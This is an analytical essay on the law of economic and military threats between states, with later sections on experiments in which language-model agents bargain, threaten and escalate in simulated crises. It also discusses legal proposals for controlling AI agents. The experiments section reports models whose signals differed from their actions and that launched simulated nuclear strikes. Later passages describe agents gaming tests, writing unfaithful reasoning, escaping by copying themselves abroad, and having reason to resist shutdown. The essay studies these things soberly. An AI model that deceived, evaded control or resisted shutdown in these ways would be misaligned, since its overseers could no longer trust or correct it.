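It also left other kinds of pressure in place. A president can still use the 1977 act to block imports altogether, even though he can no longer use it to impose tariffs, a milder measure. In March 2026 Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain, which had refused to let American forces use its bases to attack Iran. Spain's government stood by its refusal.

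On the day of the ruling, Trump turned to another statute, which allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days. It generally requires equal treatment of all countries, so it is poorly suited to punishing one. Section 301 of the Trade Act allows tariffs on a single country, but only after an investigation. Zurstrassen and Schaupp cite an investigation into German drug prices that the United States opened in June 2026. The delay matters for tariff threats, because Colombia gave in to one within a day.

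### China's export controls

The United States has its greatest leverage as a buyer and China as a supplier. *Recalibration, Shielding and Containment* (Alschner 2025) contrasts American demands that countries accept deportees or stop buying Venezuelan oil with China's use of mineral exports as leverage. The Chinese practice dates back to a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010.

Some economic pressure consists only of threats, with no measure imposed. *Tough trade*, a study by the European think tank ECFR, describes a Chinese threat in April 2020 to cut off medical supplies to the Netherlands, and threats against German cars meant to win Huawei a role in Germany's phone network.

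Export licensing suits this kind of pressure because officials can delay a licence without giving a reason, and the buyer has to guess what would speed it up. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. Because these were moves in a trade war, they fit the rule on intervention less well than a demand about courts or territory would.

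Two other disputes fit the EU's definition of coercion better. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japan to use force. China demanded that she retract the remark, stopped importing Japanese seafood and, in January 2026, banned exports to Japan's military of goods with both civilian and military uses. Takaichi did not retract it, and won a large majority in February. The definition covers pressure over a stated position, though the EU's law does not protect Japan.

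The other dispute was with the Netherlands, whose government issued an order in autumn 2025 taking control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. China relaxed the ban in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order soon afterwards. China could argue that it was responding to an injury to a Chinese owner, so this case is closer to a countermeasure than the Japanese one. But China would have to prove that the Dutch order broke international law.

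WTO rules restrict export bans, and in 2014 a WTO panel found China's earlier rare-earth quotas unlawful. States usually defend such restrictions on national security grounds, an argument that has some merit for goods with military uses.

China has also made it risky for companies to obey foreign law. An opinion piece from PubAffairs Bruxelles argues that under Chinese regulations issued in April 2026, Beijing could punish European firms for following an EU rule that made them buy critical parts from several suppliers. The firms would face a penalty whether they obeyed the EU rule or broke it.

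GTPO reports that in October 2026 China agreed to make rare-earth licences for Europe more predictable, in negotiations that also limited Chinese exports of hybrid cars. China continued to make threats. *China to respond with strong policy toolbox if EU presses ahead* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry promised to respond resolutely if the EU adopted discriminatory restrictions. On 5 November, Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reported a similar warning.

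Read literally, the EU's definition covers these warnings, since China is threatening trade measures to prevent the adoption of a law. Yet trading powers, including the EU, routinely warn that they will answer tariffs with tariffs. The five factors presumably exclude such cases, but the example shows that the definition would exclude little without them.

### Greenland

The dispute over Greenland closely resembled the example of a state that wants another's island and can threaten invasion or a loss of trade. Greenland governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark. In January 2025, shortly before taking office, Trump refused to rule out using military or economic force to acquire it.

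The threat to Greenland became more credible a year later. On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. Three days later, Trump's press secretary said that using the military to acquire Greenland was "always an option". Trump then said that the United States would get the island "the hard way" if it could not get it the easy way.

The French Sénat's *L’instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026) describes the tariff threat that Trump added on 17 January. Eight European countries that opposed the acquisition of Greenland would face an extra tariff of 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June, until there was a deal to buy the island. Six of the eight belonged to the EU and had sent soldiers to Greenland in solidarity with Denmark.

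*The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, says it is hard to imagine a clearer case of economic coercion in breach of international law. The demand supports this, because Denmark has every right to keep its territory and Greenlanders have a right to decide their own future. The harm is less clear, because a 10% tariff is painful but hardly leaves Germany or France without a choice. A test based only on severe harm could therefore miss one of the most improper demands a state can make, which is a good argument for the EU's sliding threshold.

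Some EU governments considered using the Anti-Coercion Instrument (Hajdari, 2026). It could hardly have worked in time, since the tariffs were two weeks away and an examination alone can take four months. The EU also had a list of retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had prepared in an earlier dispute and could bring in sooner.

On 21 January, Trump told the economic forum in Davos that he would not use force. Later that day he dropped the tariffs after talks with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, about a future arrangement for the Arctic. Denmark had not given up the island. The prospect of retaliation may have helped, but share prices had also fallen and Trump had something he could present as a deal, so nobody can say how much the unused instrument contributed.

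The military statements raise the old question of whether a government threatens force by calling it an option. American officials had named the territory they wanted, and American troops had just captured a head of state, so a reasonable Danish minister could have expected force. That expectation should be enough to make the statements a threat, even if American officials reply that presidents keep most options open. Under the symmetry rule, the threat was unlawful because Denmark had attacked no one.

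Denmark made a lawful threat in return. Its defence ministry confirmed that a standing order from 1952 still required Danish soldiers to fight an invader without waiting for instructions.

On 6 January the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Britain and Denmark declared that only Denmark and Greenland could decide Greenland's future. They invoked the Charter's principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity but did not accuse the United States of making an unlawful threat. Their countries depended on the United States for their own defence and for help to Ukraine, so this omission is weak evidence that the leaders thought the threat was legal.

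If Denmark had sold Greenland and later invoked Article 52 of the Vienna Convention to escape the treaty, it would have had to show that it sold because of the military threat and not the tariff threat. That might have been impossible, since it faced both at once.

### Threats before and during the war with Iran

On 2 January 2026, the day before the raid on Venezuela, Trump warned Iran that the United States was "locked and loaded" and would come to the rescue of protesters if the government killed them. Iran complained to the Security Council that the warning violated the UN Charter. Iranian security forces killed thousands of people the following week.

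This threat had a better purpose than most, but it did not stop the killing. It is the kind of threat Sadurska's approach was designed to allow, but it fails the symmetry test because Iran had not attacked the United States over the protests and the Security Council had not authorised force.

By late January the demand had changed. Trump wrote that an armada was on its way, told Iran to negotiate an agreement without nuclear weapons, and warned that the next attack would be far worse than the American strikes of June 2025. Iran replied that it would hit American bases in the region if attacked. Much of that reply was lawful, because a state may threaten to defend itself. But the bases were in Gulf countries, and the threat is harder to justify against those that had said they would not let anyone use their territory to attack Iran.

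The United States and Iran held talks in February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a letter to the Security Council, the United States reported the attack as self-defence. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concluded in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the letter identified no legal basis for the attack. If the attack had no legal basis, the earlier threats were unlawful too.

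Spain condemned the attack, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was outside international law, but many other Western governments avoided saying whether it was legal. In March the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution did not criticise the United States, which could have vetoed it.

Iran meanwhile stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by attacking vessels and threatening others. Many of the ships belonged to countries that had taken no part in the war, so self-defence could not justify attacking or threatening them. On 21 March Trump threatened that the United States would destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours. He extended the deadline several times, and on 7 April wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not comply.

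Once a war has begun, the laws of war also forbid threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians, whichever side is in the right. A defender of the United States could argue that the threat was meant to influence Iran's leaders and that some power plants are lawful targets. That argument might justify a warning about a particular plant that supplied the army, but it would hardly justify one about a civilisation.

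Hours before the deadline, Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire in which Iran agreed to let ships through. The United States and Iran both claimed victory, since Trump had accepted an Iranian proposal as a basis for talks. The threat may well have hastened the ceasefire, but reaching it had also taken five weeks of bombing. When the talks stalled, the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April.

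A blockade can do the same economic damage as an embargo, but it is armed force, because the navy stops other countries from trading too. Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, argue that American attacks on neutral ships point to Charter violations against four countries. The older law of naval warfare allows a state at war to stop neutral ships that try to run a blockade. But the country whose flag the ship flies may not have attacked anyone, and it is not obvious why another country's war should remove its protection under the Charter.

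### Have Western governments changed their position?

The EU, at least on paper, treats the 1970 clause against economic coercion as binding law. The preamble to its 2023 regulation says the clause "reflects customary international law and is thus binding" on the EU and other countries alike. Western governments had accepted the clause without agreeing on what it meant, and several of today's EU members voted against a similar text in 1974. The preamble quotes the 1970 wording, which requires that the coercing state also seek advantages, but the EU's own explanation of when coercion is wrongful omits that requirement and so makes the rule broader.

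This position suits the EU, because its countermeasures are lawful only if the coercion they respond to was unlawful. But governments usually invoke law that suits them, and other countries can use the EU's statement of customary law against it. A country whose aid the EU cuts over a domestic law can now cite that statement. The EU would reply that the cut was too mild to count as coercion or that its concern was legitimate, but it could not easily deny that the rule exists.

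The EU and the developing countries now agree that some economic coercion is unlawful, which they did not clearly do in 1974, but they disagree about whether this includes Western sanctions. The EU denies that sanctions for breaches of international law are unlawful coercion, so it can consistently oppose the General Assembly's resolutions on unilateral measures, as it still did in June 2025.

The change elsewhere is smaller. In June 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand jointly condemned "trade-related economic coercion" and its interference in sovereign choices. They objected mainly to the damage it does to the trading system, and did not declare that customary international law forbids it. American officials made a similar objection when they called China's pressure on Lithuania coercive. By 2025 the United States was using tariffs to demand the end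 of a criminal trial, so it is hard to count it as a supporter of a ban.

Even the EU's position remains untested. Trump withdrew his threat of tariffs over Greenland after four days, before any government had to vote on whether they were coercion. A Council vote that they were would have been the first official finding under the new law, and it would have been against the EU's most important ally.

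## How AI agents make and answer threats in experiments, 2024 to 2026

In every dispute described so far, people made and answered the threats. Researchers have begun to give both tasks to large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI agents. They tell a model that it leads a country or represents a business, describe a conflict, and record what it chooses.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight agents each governed an invented country for fourteen simulated days. Each day they chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and could message one another. The same model ran all eight countries in each simulation, and the researchers compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers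 told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not tell them they were in a simulation.

All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the scenario began without a conflict. The agents entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Those models are now several generations old. The researchers also scored only the severity of the agents' actions, which does not show whether any threat changed another agent's behaviour.

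### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded models' announcements separately from their actions. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

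Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do, said how it would respond to the other side, and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their scores.

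| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than signal | Fell short of signal | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. How often Claude's actions matched its signals varied greatly with the stakes, which its average doesn't show. They matched 84% of the time at the lowest levels, but 70% of its actions in the middle range and 60% in the highest went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as Claude cunningly building trust when little was at stake and then exploiting it.

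That reading is plausible but a little generous. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. So a false signal could affect the model's reputation later in the game, but it could not deceive an opponent about the move it accompanied.

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held its position or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the overall rate mostly reflects its results, but the rate for Claude's 34 threats was about the same, at 29%.

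The 27% is close to the success rate of roughly 30% that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for military threats between real states. This is probably a coincidence, since they counted only full compliance as success and left out deterrent threats. Payne's count seems to include many deterrent threats, such as Claude's warning that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. If the opponent then kept fighting with conventional weapons, the warning may have deterred a nuclear launch, but it would count as a failure under Payne's measure. The 27% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

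Using nuclear weapons was no more persuasive than threatening to use them. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated 14% of the time by one of Payne's counts (4 of 28 turns) and 18% by another.

### Carrying threats out

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often made threats but usually acted with restraint. Its opponent, Claude, concluded that GPT-5.2 was a systematic bluffer and kept advancing. In every game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons.

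One of those games shows how a record of bluffing can make a later threat useless. GPT-5.2 had signalled a major escalation and then taken a much milder action. Gemini therefore predicted that its opponent would attack conventionally and not cross the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident in the simulation then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war.

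Payne had built such accidents into the game. Any action at the nuclear level, even an alert, had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the model responsible was informed that the escalation was unintended, and no model told its opponent. Every threat relies on a promise to hold off if the opponent complies. Unexplained accidents undermine that promise, because an opponent that saw a nuclear strike could not tell whether it was an accident or a broken promise.

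The models also differed in what they threatened to destroy. In one game, Gemini threatened a full nuclear attack on the other side's population centres unless all operations stopped immediately. A government would struggle to defend that threat under the symmetry rule or the laws of war. Gemini was also the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once, in a different game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident.

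Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory moved towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return, whereas State B at least keeps its cities when it gives up an island to avoid an invasion. Some of the scenarios also pushed the models towards force. In one, they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another,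 a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Refusing to concede was probably a good strategy in the game, so it is poor evidence of how these models would weigh a concession against a war.

The effect of deadlines is similarly uncertain because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, such as the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. Still, a tester who had seen GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have badly misjudged what it might do in games with deadlines.

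### A strong ally and a weaker one

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, studied pressure within an alliance, whereas Payne's countries were enemies that could destroy each other. The scenario was the American campaign to acquire Greenland. They tested four American models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1) and one European one (Mistral Large 3). In each game, models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds.

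Four of the players' eight possible actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and withdrawing from an alliance. Some games had a neutral introduction, some presented American coercion as a real possibility, and some stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Another version mixed the framings.

In the English-language games, escalation made up 10.7% of actions after the neutral introduction, 28.6% after the coercive one and 10.9% after the legal one. All eight models escalated more after the coercive introduction, though the increase was slight for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for Kimi K2.6.

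Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing counteracts coercion, which would matter to anyone hoping to restrain agents with rules, but their comparison does not support this conclusion. The legal and coercive framings were separate versions of the game, so the 10.9% apparently comes from games in which nobody had raised the prospect of coercion. The legal introduction made almost no difference compared with the neutral one. Testing whether law offsets coercive framing would require comparing games that had only the coercive framing with games that had both. The mixed version may have allowed this, but Adl and Williams base their claim on the comparison between the separate legal and coercive versions.

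The percentages also cover all six roles. If Denmark sends troops to defend Greenland, that counts as escalation, just as an American threat to seize the island does. The category of military posturing also combines signals, build-ups and threats. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figures how often the strong ally made threats or carried them out.

A more basic problem is that Adl and Williams's main results seem to include mock runs, in which software produced artificial responses without consulting a real model. They classify 1,160 of their 3,615 archived games as mock. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real, so they rely on the English ones for their main results. But about 12% of the 2,572 English games are also labelled as mock, and the sample seems to include them. With six roles and five rounds, 2,572 games would produce 77,160 actions. Subtracting the 23 actions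 that Adl and Williams excluded for technical reasons leaves 77,137, which is exactly the size of their sample. The coercive framing may well have had a large effect anyway, but the precise figures are unreliable.

In 58 games, the United States won concessions from Denmark or Greenland without using coercion. Adl and Williams also suggest that only some models can find this peaceful route, but that finding should carry almost no weight because 49 of the 58 were Danish or Chinese games with no confirmed calls to a real model.

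Adl and Williams also tried to infer from each model's choices what it was weighing up. They assumed that the value of an action to a player was

value = α × own gain + β × reciprocity − γ × inequality − δ × rule-breaking − η × inconsistency

and looked for the weights that best explained the observed actions. A high δ, for example, means that the model tended to avoid breaking legal or political norms. Their theory predicted cooperation when 3β + 4γ was greater than α. All eight models met this condition, and Kimi K2.6 met it by the widest margin although it escalated the most. The condition is therefore a poor guide to restraint.

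The weight on rule-breaking fits the results better, at 4.64 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −1.17 for Kimi K2.6. But when Adl and Williams tested the method on artificial data, it estimated the sizes of the weights poorly, so they trust only the signs and rankings. They also stress that the weights describe how a model behaves in a given role and don't show that it has those values in general.

In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the United States, invited dialogue but added that "unilateral action remains an option", much as American officials had done. In another, Mistral Large 3 chose coercive actions and justified them in legal language, with few detectable lies. A monitoring system that looked only for false statements would miss both. International lawyers face the same difficulty with veiled threats, so they consider military deployments and timing as well as the words.

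### How models answer threats

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) used 101 short scenarios to isolate the decision to give in to a threat, which neither simulation did. In one scenario, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, tells David, a restaurant owner, that it will spread damaging rumours about his business unless he buys a listing in its directory. The model has to decide whether to give in.

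In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the target withdraws from an election.

Oesterheld and colleagues think the cause may be the models' training text. People rarely bother to make pointless threats, so when someone in a story threatens to bake very salty bread, the target probably has some reason to mind. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. Anyone could extract concessions from an agent with this habit at no risk to themselves.

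The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that the models gave varied answers and stopped yielding to pointless threats. The main experiment required this change, but because of it, the later figures do not measure how often models give in by default.

### Surrogate goals

The main experiment tested surrogate goals as a way to make threats less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) gives the agent so that anyone threatening the agent can aim at something harmless to the principal.

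Suppose David has an agent to negotiate for him, and spreading the rumours would cost ScamCo $1,000. David instructs the agent to treat ScamCo burning $1,000 of its own money as exactly as bad as the rumours. ScamCo can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and ScamCo carries out the threat, ScamCo loses $1,000 and David's reputation is unharmed.

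The agent has to care equally about the burning and the rumours. If it cared less about the burning, ScamCo would do better to keep threatening to spread rumours. If it cared more, it would give in more often and David would lose money. ScamCo also has to believe that the agent has this odd goal.

Even then ScamCo has no reason to switch, since both threats work equally well. David could solve this by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to ordinary threats. But an extortionist who failed to notice the surrogate goal would then meet more resistance and might spread the rumours.

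Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this approach leaves the threatener no worse off, unlike a commitment never to give in, so the threatener has less reason to object. David also does not need to work out how strong his bargaining position is. However, a surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion. David may still pay for the listing, and he is better off only if bargaining fails.

A surrogate goal may also give an extortionist a legally safer threat, because spreading false rumours is unlawful in many places, while burning your own money often is not. This matters less where no court can punish the more harmful threat. If State B's agent treated missiles landing in empty sea as just as bad as missiles landing on a city, and State A believed this, a failed negotiation could end without deaths.

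Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned:

- explaining the goal in the model's instructions
- fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired answers
- splitting the task into three separate requests, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers the translation
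- using the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

The three-step method uses separate requests so that the model that answers sees only the ordinary threat. If that model knew the threat was only about burning money, it might refuse because its principal would face no real harm.

For each scenario, the researchers estimated the probability p₀ that the original model gave in to the ordinary threat, and the probability p₁ that the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They then averaged (p₁ − p₀)² over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 means the two probabilities typically differ by about three percentage points. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step methods were almost as good, and instructions alone did much worse.

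A surrogate goal should also not change the rest of the agent's behaviour. David's agent, for example, should not start opposing artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but not as part of a threat, the three-step methods changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%. Instructions changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when it did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The three-step approach therefore looks like the best compromise.

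The models were old by the time the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and that model refused so many translation requests that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow plain instructions much better. The experiment shows that a model can treat the two threats alike. But a surrogate goal gives protection only if the threatener notices it, believes it and changes the threat, and the experiment had no live opponent to test this.

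### Role-play and real power

As Rivera and colleagues argue in defence of their design, a government that used an AI agent in a crisis would probably brief it much as these researchers did, with a country's goals, its history and a list of options. Role-play is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent acting for a state could make dangerous threats under a similar brief. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because escalation varied so much with the scenario.

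The evidence is weaker still for an agent that held state-like power and pursued its own ends. In these games, the script assigned the models their territorial goals, and the models had nothing of their own to lose. An agent that controlled a country's ports might be more careful than a model playing a president, or more ruthless.

The models may also be imitating the strategic literature in their training data. Payne responds that the Cold War setting cannot have dictated their choices, because the three models behaved very differently after reading the same briefs. That is fair, but the setting could still have made all three more warlike. No people played the same games for comparison, so the results do not show that the models threaten more than human leaders would.

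Role-play is better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If a model launches a simulated nuclear strike, its training does not reliably prevent it from choosing one, but a model that holds back in one scenario may not do so in another. GPT-5.2's opponents found that its restraint did not carry over between scenarios. Switching off a threatening agent is the usual remedy today, but no authority in the simulated crises could do this, so they cannot show whether the prospect would have restrained the agent.

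## Applying the rules between states to AI agents

Suppose State A's navy uses an AI agent to patrol waters that State B also claims. The agent radios one of B's drilling ships and gives it twelve hours to leave or face the consequences, much as a Surinamese officer did in 2000. Article 2(4) binds states, so the agent has broken no rule of international law. State A may have broken one, but only if the message counts as A's own act, a question lawyers call attribution.

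### When an agent's threat is a state's threat

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the rules for attributing conduct to a state, which states and courts widely accept as customary law. Article 4 covers the conduct of a state's organs, such as its navy. Under Article 7, that conduct is still attributed to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so A could not avoid responsibility by showing that its admirals had told the agent to avoid threats.

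Some private conduct is also attributable to A. If A's law had given a port company the power to police the harbour, the company's policing would be A's conduct under Article 5. Article 8 attributes to A the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If A's president later declared that the agent had spoken for the country, Article 11 would make the message A's own. If a group used AI agents to seize power in A, Article 10 would make the group's earlier threats against B A's acts.

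An agent that an oil company runs for its own purposes normally falls outside all these rules. International law does not bind companies directly, as the Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* points out. State A might still be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm from its territory, but not for the threat itself.

The Commission had people in mind when it wrote these rules. Its commentary says that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that AI agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state". That is probably too strong. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that the commentary requires only some human involvement. People decided to put the agent on the radio and wrote its instructions. It would also be odd if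 A were responsible for the conduct of a drunken sailor but not for that of the software that replaced him.

Attribution is harder when the agent is not part of a government. Under Article 8, the International Court of Justice looks for "effective control" over the particular operation. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state usually has such control over its agents because it can cut off their computing power. This is convincing for ordinary agents but not for those with state-like power, because an agent has such power only if nobody can reliably stop it. If the navy's agent copied itself to foreign computers and started making threats for its own ends, it would resemble a deserter with a stolen ship, and A would probably be responsible only for letting it escape.

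Even if the message is A's act, it may not legally be a threat of force. Unlike most writers on the subject, Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a state can break the ban on using force without meaning to. On this view, A would be responsible if its agent sank B's ship by mistake. But Buchan also holds that a threat requires a state to "manifest an intention" to use force, and that intention is critical to unlawful intervention. If no official in A meant to threaten anyone, the radio message might therefore break neither the ban on threats nor the ban on intervention.

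The word "manifest" offers a way around this. Like the rig's crew in the Suriname case, B's crew can judge only what it hears. A test based on outward appearance would treat the agent's message as a threat unless A disavowed it before the deadline. Placing that burden on A seems fair if it uses software to send messages on its navy's behalf.

### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that obey their governments except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. The idea extends an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that follow domestic law.

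A particular concern in the paper is "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to its legal promises. A human officer ordered to threaten a neighbouring state may refuse, leak the order or worry about prosecution. A henchman agent would have little reason to do any of these. It might also break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even a government that intended to keep its word would have trouble proving it.

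Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A treaty-following agent built on one could work roughly as follows. Suppose states A and B agree that their agents will not threaten each other's power grids. A's fisheries ministry then tells its agent to get a larger fishing quota from B, and the agent drafts a message that mentions how fragile B's grid is.

1. Before sending the message, the agent checks its goal and its plan for treaty problems. The goal is lawful, but the message might be a veiled threat.
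2. It finds the relevant clause and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of any tribunal that the treaty set up.
4. It estimates how likely the message is to breach the treaty and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses to send the message and looks for another way to get the quota.

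The agent follows the rule because its makers designed it to, not because it fears a penalty. That is an advantage for a rule on threats, since states have rarely faced heavy penalties for breaking Article 2(4), and Suriname paid no compensation.

Agents can also read very long documents quickly, so the paper suggests that states could write far more detailed treaties, with rules for individual military bases or undersea cables. This would help where states agree on the aim and need to settle the details, but it would have done little for the negotiators of 1970, who left "coerce" undefined because they disagreed about which kinds of pressure to forbid. The paper acknowledges that states may not want such detailed agreements.

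The biggest obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably tell whether an agent is following the treaty or only appears to be. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, and the reasoning they write down may not be what produced their answer. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law. The models correctly explained how lawyers identify custom, and their answers looked plausible. But when pressed on how they had reached those answers, the models turned out to have done a general literature search and relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits.

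That is a minor failing in a research assistant, but an agent that controls a fleet or a power grid could use the same ability to produce a plausible legal justification for a threat it had already decided to make. Better legal reasoning might make the problem worse, because human reviewers would find the false justifications harder to detect. An agent might reason that the treaty binds only states, and that it is neither a state nor a state official. The parties could close that loophole by naming their agents in the text, but they would also have to anticipate other loopholes.

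B would also need to know that A was using the agents it had shown B's inspectors, and had not kept an unrestricted one in another ministry. This problem is familiar in arms control, but it is harder with software, which is easy to copy and hide. The proposal therefore looks most useful to governments that want to keep a promise and need to convince others. It offers much less protection against an agent that no government controls.

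### Obeying the law without a penalty

Kolt considers agents that may be more capable than the people who police them, and contrasts two accounts of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a working legal system take an "internal point of view", using its rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct.

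To restrain a "bad man" agent, a court would need to be able to confiscate its assets, modify it or delete it. Kolt gives three reasons to doubt that this would work: developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether such penalties would deter an agent. An agent with the attitude Hart described would obey even if nobody could punish it. It might also respect the purpose of a rule against threats, whereas a "bad man" agent would look for words that frightened the target without technically breaking the rule.

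Kolt calls the effort to build law-abiding agents "legal alignment". Researchers test whether agents break the law and adjust the agents' design or instructions. They could also use AI systems to check other AI systems, and lawmakers could require developers to include legal compliance in the documents that shape a model's behaviour. Kolt notes that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models does not list legal compliance among the model's "hard constraints".

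Kolt raises the difficulty that agents may come to write and interpret the law that binds them. Anthropic already credits several Claude models with helping to draft Claude's constitution. States have always written their own law, and strong states have used their influence to protect the kinds of pressure they rely on. At Vienna, for example, Western governments kept economic coercion out of the article on void treaties. If agents draft treaties and advise every government on what those treaties mean, they could obtain similar concessions without anyone noticing that a negotiation had taken place.

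Existing law may also allow too much. An agent that obeyed the law could still refuse to keep supplying a city unless the city met the agent's demands, as long as no contract or regulation required it to continue. Teaching agents to respect the law would not settle whether such a refusal should be lawful.

### Contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that conflict is likely because people and human-level AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Under current law, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals turn out to differ somewhat from the company's. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

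They argue that imposing legal duties would not solve this. An AI system that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose by breaking the law. A right not to be shut down would not work either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. Such a right would also benefit the system only at people's expense.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They admit that a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since no victim would be left to sue after a breach. They rely on many small exchanges, such as people providing computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Both sides would gain from each exchange, and a side that attacked would lose all future ones.

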